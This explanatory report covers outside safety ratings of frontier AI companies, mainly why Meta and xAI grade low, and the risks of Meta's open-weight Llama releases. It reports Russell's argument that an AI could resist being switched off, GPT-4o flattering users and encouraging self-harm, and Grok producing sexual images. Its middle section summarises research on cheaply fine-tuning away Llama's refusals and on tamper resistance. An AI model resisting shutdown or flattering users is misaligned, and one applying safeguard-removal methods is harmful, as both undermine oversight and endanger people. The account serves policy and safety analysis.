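# Why Meta and xAI score low in outside assessments of frontier AI safety

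## The raters, their methods and the grades Meta and xAI received

Since 2024, outside groups have graded AI companies on what they do to keep frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, from causing severe harm. Such harm includes help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct. Some raters also count harms already happening, such as breaches of privacy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places in every edition of the best-known rating, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and Meta and xAI have always scored well below them.

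Meta, the parent company of Facebook, became known in AI for Llama, a series of open-weight models, whose trained parameters Meta published so that anyone could run and modify them. Its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, came close to the leading models but did not overtake them. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (Fortune, 2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. It is now part of SpaceX, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists it as SpaceXAI, though the Future of Life Institute still grades it as xAI.

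### What the raters read

Much of the evidence comes from safety frameworks and safety reports. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. A safety report, which companies also call a system card or model card, covers the tests and safeguards for one model.

Three texts call for developers to write frameworks. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies pledged to produce frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, stronger safeguards at high risk levels, and conditions for pausing development. Meta and xAI both signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The other two are backed by law, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A developer that signs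 the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set risk-management criteria, and can use its signature to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. They can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework.

### SaferAI and the written frameworks

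Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, studied only frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, had covered all of a company's public documents. Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported that these ratings showed inadequate risk management at leading companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. SaferAI then narrowed the scope, partly because large companies publish more, which gave the raters more to credit, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once and never promised to repeat.

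The later study grades twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated tolerance, treating them, and governing the whole process. On each criterion a company scores 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that doesn't mention the matter gets 0%, one that only acknowledges it gets 10%, and one that partly addresses it gets 25%. A company that says it "may consider" a step scores lower than one that says it "will" take it. One researcher graded the governance criteria and another graded the rest, then two more checked the marks for consistency across companies.

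Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Meta came fourth with 21%, one point ahead of Google DeepMind, and xAI tied with NVIDIA for eighth with 16%. The median was 18%, so on written commitments alone Meta was above the middle of the field and xAI only a little below it. xAI's shortfall came mostly from risk treatment, the group of criteria that covers safeguards and security, where its 5% was the lowest score of the twelve companies. Scores are low overall because SaferAI set an aspirational standard. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would still score only 54%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third.

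Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they credit a company for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good. They also take each framework at face value, so a developer that is careful in practice but documents little scores too low, while one that breaks good written promises scores too high. They cite a promise xAI broke as an example. They say outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without independent audits.

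### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch as an unfunded one-person project, out of worry that powerful future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman lists actions that a company could take to make its systems safer, looks for public evidence that the company takes them, and scores the company as a percentage in each category. The evidence is broader than SaferAI's and includes safety research and safety reports.

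The category scores can differ considerably from the totals. In the July 2025 scorecard of Stein-Perlman (2025), Anthropic scored 35% for sharing information about risks and incidents, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Meta 0%. Meta, xAI and OpenAI all scored 0% for planning ahead for dangerous capabilities. Meta's total was 5% and Google DeepMind's was 20%, whereas SaferAI's study ranked Meta above Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater chose to measure.

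In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the redesigned site, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site as mostly a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, or 37%, was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as better than none and better than any substitute then available, which seems fair because readers can click through from each number to the evidence. AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, so its scores don't cover anything Meta or xAI did in 2026.

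### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It has published four editions of its index, most recently the Summer 2026 edition in July 2026. The index draws on wider evidence than the other two ratings, and it is the only one in which a panel of outside experts sets the grades.

The staff begin with a list of indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 of them in six domains:

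- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company has actually run on its current flagship model, and who outside the company took part.
- Current harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): the same four groups that SaferAI uses.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
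- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): what the company discloses, which voluntary commitments it has joined, and how it lobbies.

Next they choose the companies. For 2026 they picked nine, mainly by rank on the public leaderboard Arena on 11 April, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from safety reports, papers, policies, interviews, benchmark results and the press. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April, meant to fill gaps on subjects that companies seldom discuss in public, such as whistleblower protection. Five of the nine answered, including Meta. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not. It had answered the survey for the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*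 (2025), but Meta had not.

The staff sort the evidence into a set of grading sheets for each domain and send them to the reviewers. The seven reviewers in 2026 included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of Montreal and the governance scholar Robert Trager of Oxford. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that fit the reviewer's expertise. They grade against a fixed description of each letter and do not rank the companies against one another. In the 2024 edition, a D in risk assessment meant that a company's assessments were "insufficient to gauge risk levels", and an F meant that it had not seriously engaged in risk assessment.

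The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so reviewers may differ on whether a single scandal outweighs several decent benchmark scores. Their letter grades are converted to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the result, whether it has four indicators or ten.

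The three ratings draw on some of the same sources. FLI takes its framework indicators and the evidence on them from SaferAI, though its own reviewers do the scoring. It also builds on AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. When all three raters mark a company down for a weak framework or a lack of research, they may be looking at much the same material.

### What the institute says it cannot see

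The most serious limit that the Future of Life Institute acknowledges is that, apart from what the occasional whistleblower reveals, its reviewers see only what companies choose to publish. A company that runs thorough tests but doesn't report them can therefore look the same as one that runs none. The institute also cannot check companies' statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It cannot grade how well a company protects its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose that, and it concedes that by focusing on documents, it may undervalue safety culture.

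The panel's makeup and methods also raise doubts. FLI acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them decide how to weigh the indicators makes the grades somewhat less consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a middling score reflects agreement or a wide split. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, pointed out that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This may or may not bias the grades against particular kinds of company, but FLI publishes its evidence sheets, so others can look into it.

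The difference between disclosure and practice is clearest in what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called operational adequacy, meaning whether an organisation has the command structure, security, caution and skill to handle dangerous AI safely. The term comes from "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", an essay he wrote in 2017 that was published in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The essay's first requirement is trustworthy command, which means that the people with legal and practical control of the project deserve that control. A project also needs research closure, the ability to keep results within a trusted group instead of releasing them by default, as well as strong security against theft and a credible commitment to the common good. Those in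 technical control need an "alignment mindset", which means they expect giving an AI the right goals to be hard and dangerous. Finally, the project needs enough resources to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The index covers only parts of this list. Company structure and whistleblower rules are relevant to command, and safety research is relevant to mindset, but the reviewers have almost no information about security. A company could therefore earn a respectable grade and still be inadequate in Yudkowsky's sense.

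### The grades

| Edition | Companies graded | Meta: grade, score, rank | xAI: grade, score, rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | F, 0.65, 6th | D-, 0.75, 5th |
| July 2025 | 7 | D, 1.06, 5th | D, 1.23, 4th |
| December 2025 | 8 | D, 1.10, 6th | D, 1.17, 4th |
| July 2026 | 9 | D+, 1.32, 4th | F, 0.65, 7th |

Meta now ranks fourth, up from near the bottom, although its score is still half of Anthropic's 2.66. xAI now has a failing grade, but DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) score lower.

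Changes in rank overstate some of the changes in score. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI led Meta by 0.17 points, and in December 2025 by only 0.07, with Z.ai between them. Meta then gained 0.22 points, which reviewers attributed to a fuller framework and more testing. It would have come fourth even without that gain, because every company that had been near it fell below 1.10. xAI lost 0.52 points, more than any other company except DeepSeek. The reviewers' complaints about xAI included sexual images that Grok had produced and the absence of anyone with defined authority over safety decisions.

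Comparisons across editions need some care because the number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37, and the panel's membership changed each time. The two newest indicators, on serious incidents and military use, both fall under current harms. Meta's grade in that domain dropped from D+ to D- between the last two editions, while its grades rose in four of the other five domains. xAI already had an F for current harms in December 2025, and its grades fell in risk assessment, frameworks, governance and information sharing. Information sharing includes an indicator for answering the survey, which xAI did not do, but the indicators have no fixed weights, so nobody outside the panel can say how much this affected its grade.

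In 2024, the Future of Life Institute took one grade step off the transparency grade of any company that did not engage with its survey. Meta had only sent links to material it had already published. It scored zero on transparency and its overall score was 0.05 short of a D-, so the penalty may have made the difference between a D- and the F it received. TIME reported that Meta's grade was the lowest of all, "despite touting its 'responsible' approach".

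Averaging the published letter grades gives lower overall scores than the published ones. In July 2026 Meta's letters, in the order of the domains above, were D+, D-, C-, F, D+ and D+. On the university scale these are worth 1.3, 0.7, 1.7, 0, 1.3 and 1.3, which average 1.05, while Meta's published score was 1.32. xAI's letters were D-, F, D, F, F and D, worth 0.7, 0, 1.0, 0, 0 and 1.0. These average 0.45, while its published score was 0.65.

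The gap arises because FLI rounds each domain score down to a letter grade. An F can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. FLI computes the overall score from the unrounded domain scores. The 2026 report doesn't print decimals for the domains, but both published totals are consistent with this method. Meta's letters are compatible with any overall score from 1.05 to just under 1.47, and xAI's with any from 0.45 to just under 0.95.

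The 2024 edition did print the decimals, which show the effect clearly. Meta's 1.50 for risk assessment became a D+, and its 0.35 for safety frameworks became an F. Meta's and xAI's letter grades that year both average exactly 0.5, but their full domain scores average 0.67 for Meta (the scorecard has 0.65) and 0.75 for xAI. That difference was enough to give Meta an F and xAI a D-. The margins were just as thin in July 2026, when Meta earned a D+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

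## Meta's open-weight releases and what they do to a developer's control, 2023 to 2024

When Meta received its F in December 2024, it had spent nearly two years building its AI strategy around models that anyone could download. A developer that has published a model's weights can do much less about misuse than one that runs its models only on its own servers, so some of the raters' questions have different answers for the two. Many of the other questions concern work a company does before release, which publishing the weights doesn't affect.

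### From a leak to a strategy

In November 2022, Meta's research lab, FAIR, released Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts and the company's first widely noticed language model. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) recounts that Galactica cited papers that didn't exist, including some on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and that Meta shut it down after three days of criticism.

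Meta was more careful with the first Llama model, in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for access, and there was no commercial licence. The full model leaked within weeks and spread across 4chan and other online communities. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that posted it, but Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, later compared the effort to keep Llama private to Swiss cheese. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to warn that people could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment.

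Meta also learned from the leak how many developers wanted the model, and its leaders began holding weekly calls about whether to release the next one openly. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, were in favour. They expected Llama to improve faster and more cheaply if outsiders could work on it. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it for a string of cyberattacks. Zuckerberg made the decision, and on 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use.

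Meta released Llama 2's weights but withheld its training data. It also restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to deter its largest competitors. The Open Source Initiative has objected to Meta's use of the term "open source".

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. The largest version of Llama 3.1 matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks, so Meta was now publishing the weights of a frontier model. By November people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times.

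Zuckerberg set out the case for open release in a July 2024 post, "Open Source Is the Path Forward". His reasons were partly commercial. Meta reaches most of its users through phones and app stores that Apple and Google control, and he did not want it to depend on a competitor's closed AI system as well. Meta also doesn't rely on selling access to its models. "Openly releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue", he wrote, contrasting Meta with closed providers. He also made a political argument, reprinted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Finally, he argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because many more people could examine them and find their flaws.

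The commercial argument explains why Meta could afford to publish its weights, but not whether doing so was safe. The argument from scrutiny is stronger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that several kinds of safety and security research need access to weights, and that closed developers make studies hard to repeat when they retire old models. Pineau was one of the paper's 25 authors, but the point doesn't depend on Meta's word. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) are more worried about open weights, but they agree in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open weights allow more open research and testing. However, when outsiders find a flaw in an open model, the developer cannot correct it in the copies people already have.

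### What a developer gives up

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it and pass it on, as Meta had already learned from the first Llama.

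The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. People normally use a closed model through the company's servers, where staff can check who the customers are, look for misuse and close accounts. They can run an open model on their own machines or on rented ones. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialist model-hosting companies could do some monitoring for the developer, though this would not reach private copies. The largest models are somewhat easier to police. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency that advises the president, they are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests have a better chance of working.

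Licence terms are a weak substitute for this control because a malicious user can ignore them. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that China's army had used an early version of Llama to build military applications.

Many companies use separate programs to filter out dangerous requests before they reach a model and dangerous answers before they reach the user. Meta could supply such filters with Llama, but a user who runs the model can switch these off too. That leaves the safeguards inside the model, chiefly its training to refuse harmful requests.

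Some benefits of Meta's open models also depend on the company having no control over them after release. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and a developer in another country can adapt one to a language that Meta neglected.

### Removing refusals from Llama models

Meta put considerable work into Llama 2's refusals. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, describes training it on examples of safe answers, then using reinforcement learning, with a separate model scoring its answers for safety. Meta also had the model answer with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give similar answers without the instruction.

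Other researchers soon showed how little of Meta's safety training survived further training, known as fine-tuning. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the model for less than $200. For comparison, Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training the Llama 2 series at about $6 million in rented computing. Of 783 harmful requests, Meta's original model refused 744 and the altered version refused five. The altered version also did slightly better than the original on two tests of general ability.

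By the following summer, removing the safety training cost almost nothing. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports doing so for under $0.50 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and under $2.50 on the 70-billion-parameter version. The earlier $200 isn't quite comparable, because it included preparing the training data, but all of these sums are trivial. Only one person has to do this, because the altered model can then circulate as freely as the original.

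Users also get around closed models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have weakened these models' safeguards through fine-tuning services that some companies sell. NTIA acknowledged this but observed that a company offering such a service can inspect the data customers send and mix in its own safety training. Meta could do neither with a downloaded copy of Llama. Lermen and colleagues also noticed that Meta's paper described its safety training and testing in detail but did not discuss the possibility that someone might deliberately train the safeguards away.

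Since these experiments, researchers have tried to build open models that resist tampering, but refusals are still easy to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. The paper scored each altered model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, including those with added defences, at least one attack that counted raised the compliance score above 0.74.

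A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed biology text that could help with weapons. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did no measurable harm to other abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

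Researchers disagree about how robust even this result is. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote one of the filtered models in a mathematically equivalent form that gave the same answers. It then learned the biology questions in its training set about as well as an unfiltered model did in the same number of steps. On questions kept out of training, it closed a little over half of the gap with the unfiltered model. This shows that filtering can look stronger than it is, but they ran each test only three times and for fewer than 300 steps, so they haven't shown that filtering fails against longer attacks.

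In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered a model's training data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. The model was small, however, and the study used ordinary medical papers as a stand-in for dangerous material.

Filtering training data would not have preserved Llama's refusals in any case. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works for keeping whole fields of science out of a model, but much less well for shaping general tendencies, such as a readiness to refuse. They also think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make that difficult.

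### The marginal-risk argument

A model without working refusals is dangerous only if it can do something dangerous. The best defence of Meta's releases starts from this point and appeals to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. If an open model only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine, removing its refusals adds little risk.

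Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a procedure for judging a particular kind of misuse. An analyst first identifies the threat and who is likely to carry it out, then assesses how much risk there would be without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add risk, asks how easily new defences could counter it, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies against this procedure and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed an added risk, but didn't conclude that the studies were wrong.

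The procedure doesn't always favour openness. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such images far easier to produce, had already been used to harm people, and could run on a phone.

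NTIA reached a similar view in July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out. It wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available" offered more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It added that an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. It advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them, but limited that advice to "currently available systems".

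NTIA itself made one of the best replies, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify holding back a model may arrive only after its release, when it is too late. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that the danger may become clear only through a major misuse, which could turn the public against openness altogether. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their procedure cannot deal with unforeseen risks and offers no way to weigh risks against benefits.

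NTIA also chose a baseline that favors new releases. It counted a risk as marginal only if it went beyond the risk from open models already in circulation. This makes sense for a government deciding whether a ban would achieve anything, but it means that each release makes the next one look safer. NTIA acknowledged this, saying that the existence of unsafe open models doesn't make it wise to release another. In 2024 the comparison with existing models also helped Meta less than its imitators, because a company that publishes the strongest open model of its day can't point to an equally strong one already available. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that Llama was the basis for more than 90% of the open models in use.

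### How the argument stands in 2026

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the model, monitor its use or stop others from removing its refusals, whether the model is weak or strong. Capability determines how much harm follows. Llama 2 seems to have led to little. Even Lermen and colleagues, who opposed a casual attitude to releasing weights, wrote that the scope for misusing the models of the time was limited. The case for releasing Llama 3.1 was probably sound as well, given what NTIA found, though it rested on thinner evidence because the model was new and much stronger.

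The same case is much harder to make for a model as capable as the best of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Kapoor and colleagues had rated this use a low risk, explicitly assuming that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption may still hold, since defenders can use such models to find and repair the same flaws, but nobody can now take it for granted.

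According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, four companies now say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They say they have responded with safeguards on access to the models and security for the weights. Publishing the weights would remove both protections.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind the most capable closed ones. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare, which is why NTIA had proposed that the government track it. Because of the delay, a developer can also often see from closed models what its own open model will soon be able to do, so it has less excuse for waiting until after release to find out.

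The marginal-risk argument therefore still works for models well below the frontier, or for those no stronger than open models people already have. For a stronger model, the developer should have to produce the evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar rule, that developers should release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Meta no longer faces this decision with its leading model, Muse Spark, because it kept the weights private.

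### Which rating criteria openness affects

Of the indicators in the 2026 AI Safety Index, openness most directly affects the one for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. A closed developer can do well on it by not offering fine-tuning or by screening what customers submit, but an open developer has to build a model that resists tampering, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The indicator for risk treatment in safety frameworks is also difficult for an open developer. It covers containing the model, safeguards in use and continued monitoring, and a developer can no longer contain a model after publishing its weights.

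Releasing a model's weights can help a company on at least one indicator. Reviewers consider whether the company supports outside safety research, including by giving researchers access to its models, and downloadable weights give them extensive access.

Most of the other criteria don't depend on how a company releases its models. Meta could test Llama for dangerous capabilities, run trials to see whether it helps people cause harm, and invite outside experts to examine it before releasing its weights. Its treatment of whistleblowers, its legal structure and its lobbying also don't depend on whether it publishes weights.

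AI Lab Watch's scores suggest that openness explains little of Meta's low total. In July 2025 Stein-Perlman gave Meta 0% for preventing misuse and 0% for preparing for extreme security, the two categories that openness affects most. Each counts for 12% of the total, and the best scores any company achieved in them were 12% and 5%. If Meta had matched both, its total would have risen from about 5% to about 7%, still far below OpenAI's 17%. This doesn't settle whether it is fair to mark an open developer down in these categories.

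Meta lost many more points on risk assessment, the largest category at 27% of the total. It scored 1% there, against 32% for OpenAI and 44% for Anthropic. Testing before release is, if anything, more important for an open-weight developer, because it cannot withdraw a model that proves dangerous. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues had urged developers to include fine-tuning in those tests, to learn what a model could do without its refusals before releasing it.

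## Meta's scepticism, xAI's missing policy and the first failing grades, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, the safety work at Meta and xAI did not reflect how much their leaders feared a catastrophe. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the danger, but the company tested Llama for some dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights. xAI published no tests and no safety policy, although Elon Musk had been calling for oversight of AI since 2014.

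### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio came to fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Bengio later sat on the panel that gave Meta its F. LeCun, who has since left Meta, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous" and "fear-mongering". The Future of Life Institute included these remarks in the evidence for its reviewers.

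LeCun argued that a language model's errors accumulate because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun also thought that text alone gives a model little grasp of the physical world. He concluded that larger language models would not lead to superintelligence, and that a dangerous system would need a design nobody had yet invented.

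He also denied that an intelligent machine would want power. He argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, whereas engineers choose a machine's objectives. Engineers could build limits into those objectives and improve them with each version, much as they gradually made jet engines reliable. The strongest form of his argument is that, although a future AI could be dangerous, nobody can do much useful safety work on a machine until its design is known, just as nobody in 1925 could have written sensible rules for jet airliners.

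The claim about language models has held up worst. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from an error, but a model can check its work, run a program and try again. Anthropic's Mythos, a language model, found and exploited software flaws on its own, which took long chains of correct steps. Someone could also do serious harm with such a model even if it isn't superintelligent and doesn't want power.

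Stuart Russell, another of the 2024 reviewers, has long argued that a machine could resist control without any drive for dominance. Almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The disagreement is then about whether engineers can specify objectives well enough to prevent this, and whether they will be able to learn from their failures. Flying became safe partly because investigators could study crashes, but engineers might not get a second attempt after building a system that people can no longer correct.

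The strongest argument against Meta starts from the premise that AI safety is ordinary engineering. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that nuclear power, biosafety and aviation are very different fields but manage risk on very similar principles. SaferAI's post on its first ratings, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, describes how the nuclear industry began estimating the probability of accidents. The early estimates were poor, but making them pushed experts to publish their methods and invite criticism, which led to a much better understanding of how reactors could fail. Meta had published nothing equivalent by the end of 2024. It had not stated how much risk it would accept or what test result would make it withhold a model.

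### Zuckerberg on open models and power

The Future of Life Institute found no public warning from Zuckerberg about catastrophic risk, although Meta aimed to build AGI. Meta's material on responsible AI dealt mainly with harms from current systems. In his July 2024 essay on open source, Zuckerberg counted "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity" among the unintended harms he thought open models made less likely. He expected large institutions running open models at scale to curb deliberate misuse by smaller actors.

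He was more worried that a few companies would control AI. Some of the institute's reviewers granted that open models might help prevent this. But power within Meta was concentrated too, since Zuckerberg held 61.1% of the shareholder votes. Proposals to change the voting structure had failed every year since 2014, so nobody else at the company could force him to withhold a dangerous model.

Meta also lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, and against parts of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Google did the same. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

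### Musk's warnings and xAI's practice

When Musk started xAI in 2023, he presented it as safer than OpenAI, which he had co-founded, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He had told US governors in 2017 that AI was an existential threat. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and urged senators to create a federal agency for AI. He also backed SB 1047, although xAI competed with the developers the bill targeted.

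Elon Musk planned to make AI safe by building one that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He reasoned that such an AI would favour humanity's survival because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming in a morality, which would raise the question of whose morality to use. But an AI could find people interesting without caring about their welfare, much as a biologist may find a parasite interesting. The plan also didn't specify anything xAI's staff could test or when they should stop development.

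Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser and the director of the Center for AI Safety, appears to have answered the Future of Life Institute's 2024 survey for the company, with unusual frankness. xAI had no cybersecurity specialists working on frontier AI in February 2024. It did not require multifactor authentication on all its platforms. It had not consulted leading experts about biological, chemical or cyber risks, and it did not monitor conversations to ban users who misused its models. Asked about a safety team, Hendrycks wrote "Not yet but interviews starting". Asked whether any internal body reviewed decisions to deploy models, he wrote "Not E's style", presumably meaning Musk's. He said that, in place of an audit team, he went to "various random meetings to see what's happening".

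xAI did have the beginnings of a policy. It told the institute that it would restrict access to a model's weights, and screen customers, once a model matched an expert virologist or could help attack critical infrastructure. It said it had not looked for early signs of dangerous capabilities during training because its models were "not frontier". This was a weak excuse by late 2024. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, Grok-2 scored 1248, only four points below Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 18 below Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta and Google had tested both of those models for biological and cyber risks.

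In a later lawsuit reported by Claims Journal, Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that co-founder Jimmy Ba disregarded this. If true, this would help explain why xAI's practice differed from Musk's warnings, but Musk was xAI's sole director and had the authority to require the testing.

### What each company had published by the end of 2024

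Meta and xAI both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to write safety frameworks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs. The deadline had not yet passed, and Meta and xAI both later published frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes them in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

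Meta had published much more than xAI about the risks of particular models. Its paper on Llama 3 included biological and cyber tests, and a separate 35-page paper covered cybersecurity. Meta also described two trials of whether Llama 3.1 would help people plan attacks. In the cyber trial, 62 employees, half of them experts, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and a second with the model as well. In the other, teams of two spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without, and specialists judged the plans. The Future of Life Institute noted that the descriptions of these trials didn't mention removing the model's safeguards. This was a serious omission because users could remove those safeguards cheaply. Meta had also not published any plan for controlling more advanced systems.

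xAI had told the institute that it worked with two outside firms, Surge and Scale, on tests before release, but it published no results for Grok-2. It had released the weights of an earlier model, Grok-1, and a blog post that listed safety research it hoped to do. It had not published any of that research.

### The first ratings

Meta received its first failing grade a year before the first AI Safety Index. In October 2023, ahead of an AI summit, the UK government published 42 best practices for frontier developers, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, including Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, compared the policies with the practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They gave each company up to two points per practice. Meta came last with 48%, an F on their scale,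 while Anthropic came first with 82%. Meta lost most of its points on securing model weights and on preventing and monitoring misuse, the areas that openness affects most. It did well on prioritising research into AI's risks. The group did not grade xAI, which was only a few months old.

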